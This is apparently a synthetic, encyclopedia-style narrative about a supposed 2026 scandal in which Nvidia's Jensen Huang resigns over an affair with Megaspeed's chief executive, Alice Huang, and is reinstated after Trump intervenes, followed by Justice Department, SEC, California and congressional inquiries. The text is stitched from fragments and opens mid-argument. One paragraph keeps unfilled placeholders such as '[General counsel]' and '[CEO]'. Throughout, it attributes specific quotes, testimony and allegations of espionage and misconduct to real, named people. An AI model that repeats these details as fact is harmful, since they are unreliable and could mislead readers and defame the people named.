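Trump may also have exaggerated his influence, as he had an interest in taking credit for a popular decision. He said the fall in Nvidia's share price had made it "a lot easier to convince them" than it would have been a week and a half earlier. The directors might have resisted him if the price had held up, and they might eventually have taken Huang back without his intervention if it had kept falling.

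### What Blanche's assurance covered

The public learned of Blanche's assurance mainly through President Trump, who wrote on 23 November that Blanche had confirmed the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. According to Orton, Trump also wrote that Huang's return posed no national security risk.

The first part covered only Jensen Huang, and only the evidence the government had at the time. Blanche left open the possibility that prosecutors would charge him later. On CNBC, Trump said the Justice Department felt that Huang was "exonerated", then added, "I don't know what word you want to use." That word was wrong because it implies that investigators had finished and cleared him. The department's criminal investigation of Megaspeed was still open, and Huang's dealings with the company could become part of it.

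The assurance also did not cover Nvidia itself, its other executives, Megaspeed or Alice Huang. Earlier in the month, Blanche had told reporters that the department had not concluded whether Alice Huang was a Chinese spy and was "investigating or looking at it". Trump told CNBC that if Nvidia's customers had resold its chips, that was a problem "they may have into the future". He also urged Nvidia to keep investigating its own export compliance.

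The security assurance is harder to assess. An executive can be a security risk without breaking any law, for instance if a foreign government can pressure him or if he talks carelessly. Clayton, the intelligence chief, was better placed than Blanche to judge this, but no account of the weekend quotes him directly. The New York Times reported that Trump acted "despite concerns from his own national security agencies". A senior official told Curi and colleagues that the intelligence had never established that Huang was compromised, which is weaker than saying the agencies had ruled it out.

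CNBC's interviewer raised a New York Times report that Alice Huang had been in contact with an officer of the Ministry of State Security during the affair. "Well, who isn't in contact?" Trump replied, according to the transcript in *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026). He added that losing Jensen Huang's brainpower would be a far bigger threat, which is a reason to accept a security risk but does not show that there was none.

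Trump said the government had given its assurance "with everything we know". CBS News' *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia board and "convinced them" to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes him saying that the government "has no reason to believe" that the return was a risk. Nvidia's directors left out these qualifications and said they were confident that the reinstatement "poses no national security risk". They had made a similar mistake on 8 November, when they expressed confidence in Huang on the day they opened their inquiry. Trump was still calling Huang "absolutely fine" on security a few days later, according to Sinkewicz's *Trump doubles down on support for Nvidia CEO amid national security concerns* (2026).

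### The vote and its terms

Nvidia announced the unanimous vote shortly before the stock market opened on 23 November. Moments earlier, Trump had told a PBS reporter by phone that Huang was "back where he should be". When asked what he meant, Trump said, "he will be soon hopefully".

Huang regained all three of his positions immediately. Jones stayed on as chair above him, and Kress went back to running only the finances. The independent directors' investigation into the reported foreign intelligence effort would continue to its conclusion, with Huang's cooperation. Nvidia also began looking for a chief compliance officer, who would report to the board's governance committee and so could raise concerns without going through Huang.

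The announcement did not mention the relationship with a subordinate or any penalty for breaking the company's code. Six days earlier, Jones had told investors that Huang resigned after disclosing behaviour inconsistent with that code. After his return, Huang told employees he was "terribly sorry", but Nvidia did not explain publicly why the breach no longer prevented him from holding the post.

The board came closest to explaining its decision when it said that, after several meetings with Huang, it was satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead". Few people had doubted his ability, but a board would not normally need to vouch for a chief executive's honesty, so the mention of candor supports Wired's report that the directors had lost confidence in what he was telling them. What Huang said to restore their confidence is still unknown.

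### The jump in the share price

Nvidia's shares opened at $165.57 that morning, up 33%, according to Huamani and Madhani. The shares had closed at $125.53 on Friday, so the rise was closer to 32%.

| | Share price | Below October's high of $239.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Close on 11 November, just before the resignation | about $174 | 27% |
| Close on 20 November | $125.53 | 48% |
| Opening on 23 November | $165.57 | 31% |

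At the opening, the shares had regained about a third of their losses since October and more than 80% of their losses since Huang's last day in the job. The gain of $40 a share added about $970 billion to Nvidia's market value. The shares slipped slightly by the close, ending the day up about 31%, and fell somewhat further on Tuesday.

The $970 billion increase can't all be attributed to Huang's management. The S&P 500 rose 4.7% that day, and Nvidia's rise accounts for only one or two percentage points of that, so investors were also buying other companies' shares. They had also just learned that the attorney general reportedly had no evidence against Huang and that the president would go to great lengths to help Nvidia. Either piece of news could have raised Nvidia's share price. But if even a quarter of the increase was due to confidence in Huang himself, investors thought he was worth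 about $240 billion to the company.

### Whether the board was right

The directors' best defence is their duty to the company and its shareholders. Courts in Delaware, where Nvidia is incorporated, generally leave business decisions alone if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal conflict of interest. Nvidia's code sets dismissal as the maximum penalty for a breach, so it did not require them to keep Huang out. Since 17 November they had also questioned him again and heard from the government, and it is sensible for a board to reconsider when it gets new information.

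Nvidia also had no obvious successor to Huang, and the search had only just begun. Kress could have run the company for some months, but leaving the finance chief in charge would have been harder after the news of the accounting inquiry.

The first argument against the decision is that the inquiry was unfinished. Joon Kim, a lawyer, had been leading it for 13 days. Employees he wanted to interview about Huang were now working for Huang again, and the directors who would receive his report had already declared "every confidence" in Huang. If Kim found that Huang had told Alice Huang something confidential, the directors would have to remove Huang a second time, probably against the president's wishes.

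Trump's role makes this worse. His administration decides which chips Nvidia may export, and it was conducting a criminal investigation of one of Nvidia's customers. There is no public evidence that Trump made a threat or offered a favour, but the board would have found it hard to refuse him even if he did neither. Trump said, as praise, that "some other board would have fought it". *Trump’s Bet on Jensen Huang and Nvidia Carries Political Risks* (Wright, 2026) treats the episode as a show of the White House's raw political power, and warns that investigations in Congress could hurt both Trump and Vance. Huang also owed his job partly to Trump after his reinstatement, which could make him slower to oppose the administration when Nvidia's interests required it.

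Senate Democrats objected at once. Chuck Schumer, their leader, said the rush to reinstate Huang showed "the need for Congress to act", and Elizabeth Warren wanted to know which officials had given the board its security advice. Her question matters because a written assessment by intelligence analysts would be much more credible than a phone call from a politician who wanted Huang back.

The directors also had money at stake. If Jones still held the roughly seven million shares that YAC News attributes to him, their value rose by about $280 million at the opening. Other shareholders gained in proportion, so this was not a conflict of interest in the usual sense.

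The board had good reasons to want Huang back, but much weaker reasons to settle the matter that Monday. It could have appointed him provisionally until the committee reported, which is close to what the petitioners had asked for. Investors would probably have welcomed that almost as much, and the directors would have found it easier to act on whatever Kim found.

### Sam Altman's return to OpenAI

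Huamani and Madhani compare Huang's return with that of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, and agreed within five days to take him back. In both cases, the directors doubted their chief executive's honesty and underestimated his support.

OpenAI's directors risked losing almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees, who threatened to leave and had an offer of jobs from Microsoft, its main investor. Nvidia's directors instead faced a falling share price and pressure from a president. OpenAI's board also belonged to a non-profit organisation whose first duty was to its mission, so investors' losses were a weaker reason to give in. Altman's dismissal did not involve a suspected spy or a criminal investigation of a customer.

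OpenAI took more precautions than Nvidia when it brought Altman back. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left, and he returned without a seat on the board. He regained the seat in March 2024, after outside lawyers finished reviewing the events around his dismissal. Nvidia kept the same directors and gave Huang his seat back at once, while its lawyers were still investigating.

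## Investigations by governments, Congress and the board

All the investigations continued after Huang's return. In the first week of December 2026, three US authorities, Singapore's police, committees in both houses of Congress and Nvidia's directors were still looking into parts of the affair. None had announced charges against Jensen Huang, Alice Huang, Nvidia or Megaspeed. The Commerce Department had put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November, the main official measure by then.

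| Investigator | Main question | What it can compel | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Whether Megaspeed or others broke export law | Documents and testimony through a grand jury, and searches with a warrant | Open; prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Possible accounting problems at Nvidia | Documents and testimony, once it opens a formal investigation | Reportedly at an early stage |
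| California attorney general | Whether chips or secrets reached China and whether Nvidia misled investors | Documents and testimony | Served a subpoena on 19 November |
| Singapore police | Not disclosed | Evidence and interviews in Singapore | Open |
| House committees | The risk to national security | Documents and testimony | Interviewed Huang and Nvidia's general counsel |
| Senate Banking Committee | How the government enforced its chip controls | Documents and testimony | Commerce secretary due on 17 December |
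| Nvidia's independent directors | Whether a foreign intelligence service targeted Huang | Company records and staff cooperation only | Open, with no deadline |

### The Justice Department's case

The Commerce and Justice departments confirmed the criminal investigation of Megaspeed in a joint statement on 17 November. Justice leads the investigation, with help from BIS. Justice said the departments would pursue Megaspeed as far as the law allows over "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". The departments described Alice Huang only as Megaspeed's chief executive and did not mention spying or Jensen Huang.

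Much of the statement defended the two departments' record. They said that under Trump, prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars, and export penalties had risen eighteenfold from the Biden years. The prosecutions show that the government pursues chip smugglers, but they do not explain why a case that Commerce opened in 2024 had produced no charges. The increase in penalties covers all kinds of export cases, so a few large settlements could account for most of it.

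To convict Megaspeed of an export crime, prosecutors would have to prove that it broke the rules wilfully. They could try to show that its managers knew it was really a Chinese company and hid this from suppliers, or that they knowingly sent chips to China. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, and individuals face up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, so they have until the middle of 2029 for the first large deliveries, made in June 2024, though they are under pressure from Congress.

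The Justice Department sent Nvidia subpoenas in the weeks before 2 December, according to ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026). It wanted information about Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of Supermicro servers, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports that the department had already charged three men tied to Supermicro, including a co-founder, in the server case in March. Supermicro says Megaspeed has never been its customer or an end user of its products. Nvidia says it cooperates with all government requests for information.

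Unnamed sources told both news organisations that prosecutors regard Nvidia as a witness. Attorney General Todd Blanche said only that Nvidia was cooperating and was "not a target", in a Fox News appearance on 2 December. The Justice Department's manual defines a target as someone whom prosecutors have substantial evidence against and will probably charge. A person whose conduct falls within the investigation is a "subject", so Blanche's remark could describe a subject as well as a witness. Prosecutors can also reclassify a witness after reading the documents.

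Blanche has left open the possibility of charges against Huang too. He said anyone at Nvidia who turned out to have committed a crime would face charges, "whether it's their CEO or someone lower" (Ma, 2026, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated' but AG Blanche leaves open*). This contradicts Trump's claim that the department considered Huang "exonerated".

Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the department had held no formal investigation of Huang, according to Raw Story's *Todd Blanche cleared Nvidia CEO without ever opening formal probe into him* (2026). If they are right, Blanche's assurance to Nvidia's board that the government had no evidence against Huang was true but weak, because nobody had set out to collect any. The assurance still had some value, since the Megaspeed investigators and the intelligence agencies might have come across evidence of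 a crime in their own work.

Trump had said on 9 November that the FBI was "looking into" a matter involving Huang, according to Public Trust Tracker. That need not conflict with Reuters' account, because FBI agents can make preliminary enquiries, called assessments, before they have grounds to open an investigation.

### Whether Alice Huang was a spy

Blanche told reporters in mid-November that his department had not concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese spy, Reuters reported in *US Justice Department has not concluded Alice Huang was Chinese spy* (2026). When asked whether the FBI was investigating reports that she worked for the Chinese government, he answered "of course", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Justice Department hasn't concluded Alice Huang was Chinese spy*.

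US intelligence officials had reportedly reached that conclusion months earlier. Blanche may have doubted their evidence, or he may have been applying the stricter standard of a criminal court. The case against her seems to rest largely on surveillance. Using that evidence in court could show Beijing how the agencies collected it, so they might prefer to give up a prosecution.

The government would also have to bring her to court. Reuters could not establish where she was, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China. A court may therefore never decide whether she is guilty, and the FBI can close such an inquiry without publishing its findings.

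### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore's police said on 30 October that they were still investigating Megaspeed, but did not describe the investigation's scope. The Ministry of Home Affairs said the next day that no part of the government had looked into whether Alice Huang worked for an intelligence service, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Opens Inquiry as Singapore Police Investigate Megaspeed* (2026). So the police investigation is not evidence that Singapore suspected her of spying.

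Singapore's investigation may not be about export controls. The ministry said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export restrictions, though it acts against fraud and dishonesty. A company in Singapore does not necessarily break Singaporean law by sending Nvidia chips to China, but it may if it lies to the seller about who will use them. Singaporean prosecutors took this approach in February 2025, when they charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. This could matter if the United States wanted someone extradited from Singapore, because extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

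In September 2025, three months after its officers accompanied BIS agents on their visit to Megaspeed, Singapore asked the United States for help. It says it received "limited information or assistance". A fraud case depends heavily on what the buyer told the seller, and without records of that, the Singaporean police would have struggled to establish whether anyone had lied. Many of those records were in California, where Nvidia and Megaspeed's main known supplier, Aivres, are based. BIS had requested Nvidia's records in May.

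There may be an innocent explanation, because US law keeps evidence given to a grand jury secret and prosecutors generally need a court's permission to pass it to a foreign government. The Justice Department says it does not comment on continuing investigations, and the joint statement does not address Singapore's complaint. Each country had access to evidence that the other lacked. American investigators could obtain the sellers' files, and Singapore's police could question Megaspeed's staff.

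Most of Megaspeed's chips went to Malaysia, but Malaysia's role is known mainly from Megaspeed's own account. The company said in December 2025 that BIS, Nvidia and Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry had all examined its operations in the previous six months and found no illegal transfers. It published no findings from either government. BIS later listed Megaspeed over a "significant risk" of diversion, which makes the company's claim hard to accept at face value, at least for the American review.

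Malaysia has a more direct legal interest than Singapore in finding missing chips. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export advanced American AI chips or to ship them through the country. If Megaspeed's chips left Johor for China without a permit, that could be an offence under Malaysian law, regardless of US export rules.

### California and the shareholders

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on Nvidia, which is based in Santa Clara, four days before Huang's reinstatement. He wants to know whether advanced chips or confidential information went to China and whether Nvidia misled investors and the public, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to the agency's *California attorney general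 subpoenas Nvidia over chips, former CEO's affair* (2026).

A state cannot enforce federal export controls, so Bonta is relying on California's securities law. He could base a case on what Nvidia knew about the risk of smuggling and what it told investors, without having to prove that the company helped anyone smuggle chips. One obvious statement to examine is Nvidia's October 2025 assurance about Megaspeed, which left out that Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed.

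Bonta said that Nvidia's conduct "raises bright red flags", which is strong language given that he has only just asked for the documents. *Nvidia hit with California subpoena over Jensen Huang scandal* (Mollman, 2026) points out that a subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing and that California had not established any. Bonta is also an elected Democrat and has something to gain from challenging a company the president has championed. But he doesn't answer to Trump, and Blanche's assurances about Huang do not bind him.

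CBS News reported in November that a shareholder had also sued Nvidia and Huang over the affair. In a federal case of this kind, shareholders generally have to show that the company made a misleading statement, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Nvidia's shares fell far enough to make the loss plausible. Knowledge will be much harder to prove, because investors usually can't demand internal documents until a judge has refused to dismiss the case. Until then, their lawyers will depend heavily on what Congress and the press find.

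The SEC's accounting inquiry is the hardest of these to assess, because no one has publicly reported which figures its staff are checking. It may be unrelated to Megaspeed.

### The House and Senate inquiries

The House inquiry began on 4 November, when three Republican committee chairs invited Huang to a closed briefing. John Moolenaar, Brian Mast and Rick Crawford, who lead the China, Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees, wrote that Congress had to establish "the extent to which U.S. national security has been placed at risk". They wanted to ask about his dealings with Alice Huang and about Nvidia's security procedures.

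After Huang resigned, the chairs increased their demands, giving him until the evening of 13 November to confirm a transcribed interview on 1 December or face a subpoena, according to *Nvidia keeps its Jensen Huang probe open as Congress calls him in* (Stanciuc, 2026). A transcript is much more useful to investigators than a briefing because they can compare it with documents and other witnesses' accounts. Knowingly lying in such an interview can be a crime even if the witness is not under oath. Huang agreed to appear voluntarily. Committee members and staff questioned him on 1 December and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day.

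The Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, had been interested in Huang for much longer. In March 2026 two of its members, Democrat Elizabeth Warren and Republican Jim Banks, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate whether Huang's public remarks about smuggling had misled officials into granting Nvidia licences for China. The public had not yet heard of Alice Huang. The committee called Jensen Huang as the only witness at its 3 December hearing, titled *Protecting America's AI Advantage*.

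By the end of that hearing, several senators were as angry with the Commerce Department as with Nvidia. Democratic senator Andy Kim said Teter had told investigators the previous day that Commerce had given him direct access to shape export rules before issuing them. Kim also said Teter had shared draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). Kim was summarising a closed interview, so the full exchange may differ from his account.

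Officials often consult companies about technical rules because they need engineers to tell them which chips a limit would cover. Sending drafts to Chinese customers would be much harder to defend, because those customers could buy or rent chips before the restrictions took effect. Any judgment of Teter's conduct would depend heavily on which drafts he sent, when, and whether anyone at Commerce had agreed.

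### Lutnick's subpoena

In mid-November the Commerce Department said that Lutnick had "proactively agreed" to appear before the Banking Committee. The committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, wanted him to appear on 10 December, but by 1 December Lutnick had backed out. Scott indicated that he might issue a subpoena, according to ABC News' *GOP Senate chair floats subpoena after Lutnick backs out of appearance* (2026). Bragg (2026), in *GOP senator floats Lutnick subpoena after he backs out of testimony*, wrote that the reversal could further strain Lutnick's relations with Republicans and with others in the administration.

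Lutnick then agreed to a closed-door interview. On 2 December, after the White House had become involved, he also agreed to a public hearing on 17 December. "I have nothing to hide," he wrote on X. *Senate Votes to Subpoena Lutnick if He Skips Dec. 17 Hearing* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott had also written to Lutnick on 1 December, telling him to preserve all records about Nvidia and Megaspeed.

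At the end of Huang's hearing the next day, the committee authorised Scott to subpoena Lutnick if he fails to appear. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, proposed the subpoena, and the members approved it by voice vote with no audible objection.

The vote puts more political than legal pressure on Lutnick. If he ignored a subpoena, the Senate could hold him in contempt, but the Justice Department, which is led by another cabinet member, would decide whether to prosecute him. The law that lets the Senate ask a court to enforce its subpoenas largely excludes executive officials acting in their official capacity. But the committee that voted to compel Trump's commerce secretary is led by Trump's own party, and Lotz and Pantazi call the scandal one of the few issues on which Republican senators have broadly defied him. That pressure would make it difficult for Lutnick to withdraw a second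 time.

Senators are likely to ask him whether he delayed action against Megaspeed. They may also ask what he did with the classified memo about Huang that reportedly reached him in the spring, around the time his department cleared Chinese companies to buy H200 chips. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, also wants to question Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

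Scott and Warren also said they were open to subpoenaing Nvidia's entire board. The directors could say who had assured the company that Huang was no security risk and whether they had seen anything in writing, but they would probably refuse to discuss advice from their lawyers, including those running the internal inquiry.

### The directors' inquiry and the new compliance jobs

The independent directors have continued their inquiry through Huang's resignation and return. Joon Kim, the former federal prosecutor leading it, has no published deadline, and Nvidia has not promised to release his findings.

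Kim has good access to what happened inside Nvidia. The company's code requires employees to cooperate, and his team can search company email and see who opened which files. He cannot compel Alice Huang or Megaspeed to answer questions, or the government to hand over its surveillance. If Jensen Huang sent Alice Huang a confidential document through a company account, Kim should be able to find it, but he would probably have only Jensen Huang's word for anything the two said in person. A report that found no leak would therefore be much less reassuring about conversations than about documents.

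Nvidia may also share the results with prosecutors, even if it never publishes a report, because the Justice Department treats companies more leniently when they investigate themselves and hand over what they find. But several authorities and at least one shareholder are looking for documents they can use, so Nvidia has just as much reason to be careful about what it puts in writing.

The chief compliance officer Nvidia has been seeking since 23 November will report to the board's governance committee, while the existing export compliance teams report to the board's new committee on national security and exports. Nvidia has not explained how the two will work together. If a member of the export team distrusted a customer, it is unclear whether the new officer could block the sale or would only hear about it from the other committee. The appointment will be most useful if one person has the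 authority to stop a shipment while the company checks the customer.

### Treasury and Commerce over the blacklist

The argument over Megaspeed inside the Trump administration became public on 13 November. Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury and other departments had agreed to put Megaspeed on a list of companies that threaten national security, but that Commerce "has the pen". Axios had reported two days earlier that officials in the administration increasingly believed Lutnick was holding up action. Asked about Lutnick on 16 November, Trump said, "He might have delayed it."

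Bessent's phrase describes the procedure fairly well. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides on additions to the Entity List by majority vote. But Commerce chairs the committee, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drafts and publishes the rule that puts the committee's decision into effect, so a slow Commerce Department can delay a listing that other departments support.

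BIS had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and listed it ten days after Bessent spoke, which is the strongest evidence for his account. BIS may have received new evidence in those ten days, but public pressure more likely sped up the listing. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has also challenged Commerce's handling of the restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Commerce says it has enforced its rules aggressively.

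Lutnick's best defence may be that the Justice Department had taken over the case and may have wanted Commerce to wait. Secrecy was a weak reason to wait after the June 2025 inspection, but Lutnick could still show that the delay was not his decision. If Justice made a written request for the delay, he could settle much of the question by producing it on 17 December.

The delay probably mattered in practice, because some equipment evidently reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary after Nvidia stopped selling to the company. A listing would have made it illegal for server makers and dealers to supply Megaspeed without a licence.

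### Remote access and chip tracking

The rule on renting chips abroad, which took effect on 19 November, is the largest policy change to follow the scandal. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, although Commerce's BIS normally writes export rules. This suggests that Commerce had lost some control over chip policy even before it listed Megaspeed.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the policy a stronger legal basis. The BIS rule works mainly by requiring a licence to supply the chips, while the bill would give Commerce explicit authority over remote access to them, so it could regulate the rental directly. BIS concluded in 2009 that renting out a computer is not an export, and operators would find it harder to make that argument in court if the bill passed. A later administration could also withdraw the November rule on its own, but would need Congress to repeal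 the act.

The scandal gave the bill's supporters a vivid example to cite, but they have little time left to get the bill through the Senate. The House passed it in January 2026, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, seventeen days after Lutnick is due to testify. If the Senate has not passed the bill by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. The administration's rule may also have made the bill seem less urgent to some senators.

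Tracking would address the other half of the problem by showing where chips are after someone has bought them. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require exported advanced AI chips to have a way to verify their location. One method is to send a chip a coded message from a server at a known location and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server in Singapore messaged a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, the reply would arrive at least 25 milliseconds after the message was sent. A chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of the server, which would place it in Johor or nearby and rule out China.

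A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a congested network can delay a signal from nearby. Nvidia has opposed building remote shut-off switches into its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. A location check can also make buyers suspicious, even if it cannot disable anything. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible security risks in the H20, after American lawmakers had called for tracking. Customers outside China would probably face little inconvenience, as a data centre has little reason to hide its address from its supplier.

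If Megaspeed's chips had included such a feature, Nvidia could have checked most of the running ones in a day, and Bloomberg's count of missing chips would have been much easier to confirm or refute. But the check works only on chips that have power and a network connection. Much of the equipment the BIS official saw at Sedenak in 2024 was still in boxes, so someone would have had to go back and open them to check it.

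## What Huang told Congress on 1 and 3 December

Jensen Huang testified under oath twice in the first week of December 2026, first behind closed doors in the House and then in public in the Senate. He admitted that smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips and that he had kept his affairs from the board, but denied giving Alice Huang anything confidential. Between the two sessions, Nvidia's general counsel gave a different account of when Huang learned that the company had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

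### The House interview

Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House Foreign Affairs and China committees, questioned Huang on 1 December alongside each committee's senior Democrat. The interview lasted nearly 12 hours. The transcript, which the chairs released three days later, is 253 pages long, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026).

Huang also said "I don't know" 122 times, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Together, these answers average about one per page. The count is a crude measure, because lawyers tell witnesses under oath not to guess, and a lawmaker who repeats a question will get the same answer.

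The subjects he could not remember are more revealing. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he did not know or recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what the sales were worth, what checks Nvidia had made on the company or why it had stopped selling to it. The committee's majority complained that he had had 27 days to prepare. He was out of Nvidia for 11 of those days and presumably could not ask its staff for figures, but he had been back for more than a week and must have expected questions about Megaspeed.

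He said he had held a US security clearance at various times, but he did not recall whether he had an active one or whether he had told the government about his affairs while he held one. US rules require people with clearances to report continuing intimate contact with foreign nationals. He may have broken those rules if his clearance was active while he was seeing Alice Huang and he did not report the relationship. The government keeps records of who holds a clearance and what they report, so Congress does not need to rely on his memory.

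Huang also told the House that he had not been aware of Chinese intelligence's interest in his technology. He said he had no knowledge of the Ministry of State Security, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). In his written statement to the Senate two days later, he said he "of course" knew that China wanted the most sophisticated AI chips. The two statements do not strictly conflict, because a government can want chips without sending spies to get them. Still, it is surprising that Huang had apparently never thought about espionage after years of arguing with Washington about keeping chips from China.

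Mast and Moolenaar accused him of "willful blindness". They were probably using the phrase loosely, but it has a legal meaning that could matter to Nvidia. Under the export regulations, a seller "knows" that a buyer will divert goods if the seller is aware of a high probability of it, and investigators can infer that awareness from a deliberate effort to avoid the facts.

### The general counsel's account

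Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified for nine hours on 2 December. Mast told reporters afterwards that Teter's statements "absolutely" contradicted Huang's (Paoletto, 2026, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*). The Wall Street Journal reported that both chairs considered Teter forthright and thought Huang had sidestepped their questions (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Nvidia Lawyer Contradicts Jensen Huang*).

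The clearest contradiction concerns Nvidia's decision in June 2025 to stop selling to Megaspeed. Huang testified that he learned of it "quite a bit later". Teter testified that he had told Huang "right away", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026), which quotes the transcript the chairs released on 7 December. "I told him that we should do it, and he accepted it," Teter said.

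[General counsel]'s version is kinder to [CEO] in one way, because it means he agreed to cut off a company run by a woman he was having an affair with. But it also means he took part in a decision about her business, which [company]'s conflict-of-interest rules forbid. [Legislator] told [news outlet] he believed [general counsel] had not known about the affair. If so, [general counsel] could not have realised that he should have taken the matter to someone else.

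Huang's version would explain how he could keep seeing Alice Huang without sensing that his company distrusted hers. He may have forgotten a short conversation about one customer among thousands, although most people would remember being told to cut off a lover's company. Teter has his own reasons to be careful, since Huang had repeatedly testified the day before that Teter was responsible for export compliance and checking customers. An email or meeting note from June 2025 might settle the question, but Huang told the House that he routinely deletes his messages, so investigators may have to look for it in Teter's files.

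The chairs also write, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), that Alice Huang asked for information about Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed and that Nvidia contacted the US government in response. They want to know whether Jensen Huang had Nvidia take "improper actions" on her behalf. Suppliers sometimes make enquiries for a large customer, so the contact could have been routine. It would look much worse if he passed on the request himself, or if Nvidia acted on it after it had stopped trusting Megaspeed.

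Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Teter had also testified that Alice Huang asked Jensen Huang for a government relations job at Nvidia. An intelligence service would value an agent in that job, because the holder would talk to officials about export rules. But an executive whose company was in trouble might want the job for ordinary reasons. Nvidia's statement after the interview described Teter's testimony as part of a "strong partnership between industry and government" and did not address these points.

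### Smuggling and Megaspeed

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang for about three hours on 3 December. He had turned down its invitation to a public hearing on AI in June, according to the committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang's Declination to Testify* (2026).

Tim Scott, the Republican chair, asked whether Megaspeed or anyone else was smuggling chips. Huang replied that he "regretfully" believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, and that there were "sources of leakages" along the supply chain between Nvidia and the data centres. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) gives the full exchange.

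This was a large change from May 2025, when he told reporters in Taiwan that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". House members had asked him repeatedly on 1 December whether he stood by that remark. He answered by describing Nvidia's compliance procedures and then said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them.

He was much more guarded about Nvidia's own sales. He wrote that it was his "belief" that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them to China or would do so. This statement could be true even if Nvidia had sold thousands of chips to smugglers, as long as nobody at the company believed at the time that they were smugglers. It also leaves out customers that Nvidia suspected without being sure.

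He used similar wording about Megaspeed: "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." Scott noticed the past tense and told him that most of the senators now thought it apparent that Megaspeed had diverted chips. Huang wrote that recent news reports had raised further questions and that Nvidia was investigating. When Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked about Megaspeed's affiliates, he said that Nvidia was still looking into them, including some it had learned about only from the press. Nvidia had made Megaspeed an official partner in 2023, which had given it three years to identify the affiliates.

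### Why Nvidia stopped selling

Huang told the senators that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's staff inspect some boxed equipment at a data centre, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). According to the House majority, he had not known or recalled the reason two days earlier. Somebody at Nvidia had probably told him in the meantime, so his explanation is better evidence of what Nvidia now believes than of what he knew in 2025.

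The explanation is plausible. In September 2024, a US official found much of the Nvidia equipment at Megaspeed's site in Johor still in boxes. In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records, which could easily have led Nvidia to send its own inspectors. If Nvidia's staff tried to open the same boxes the official had seen, the equipment had sat unused for about nine months, which would be hard to explain for a company that was still buying more. But Huang's reported testimony does not identify the data centre, and the boxes may have come from a later delivery.

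The reason casts further doubt on the Nvidia spokesman's statement in October 2025 that visits to Megaspeed had "found no evidence of diversion". He said the latest visit had taken place that week, so staff may have looked inside the boxes by then. If they had not, he was relying on an inspection that Nvidia had found inadequate to reassure the public.

Nvidia's refusal to sell also failed to stop deliveries. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after the refusal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). This fits Huang's description of leaks along the supply chain and suggests that such a refusal is of limited use unless Nvidia enforces it on server makers and dealers.

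### Fleet Intelligence

Huang's main technical answer to smuggling was Fleet Intelligence, a system Nvidia has deployed to help verify a chip's identity and location. It is meant to work beyond Nvidia's immediate customers, so Nvidia could learn that a server it sold to a manufacturer in Taiwan was running in Malaysia or Shanghai.

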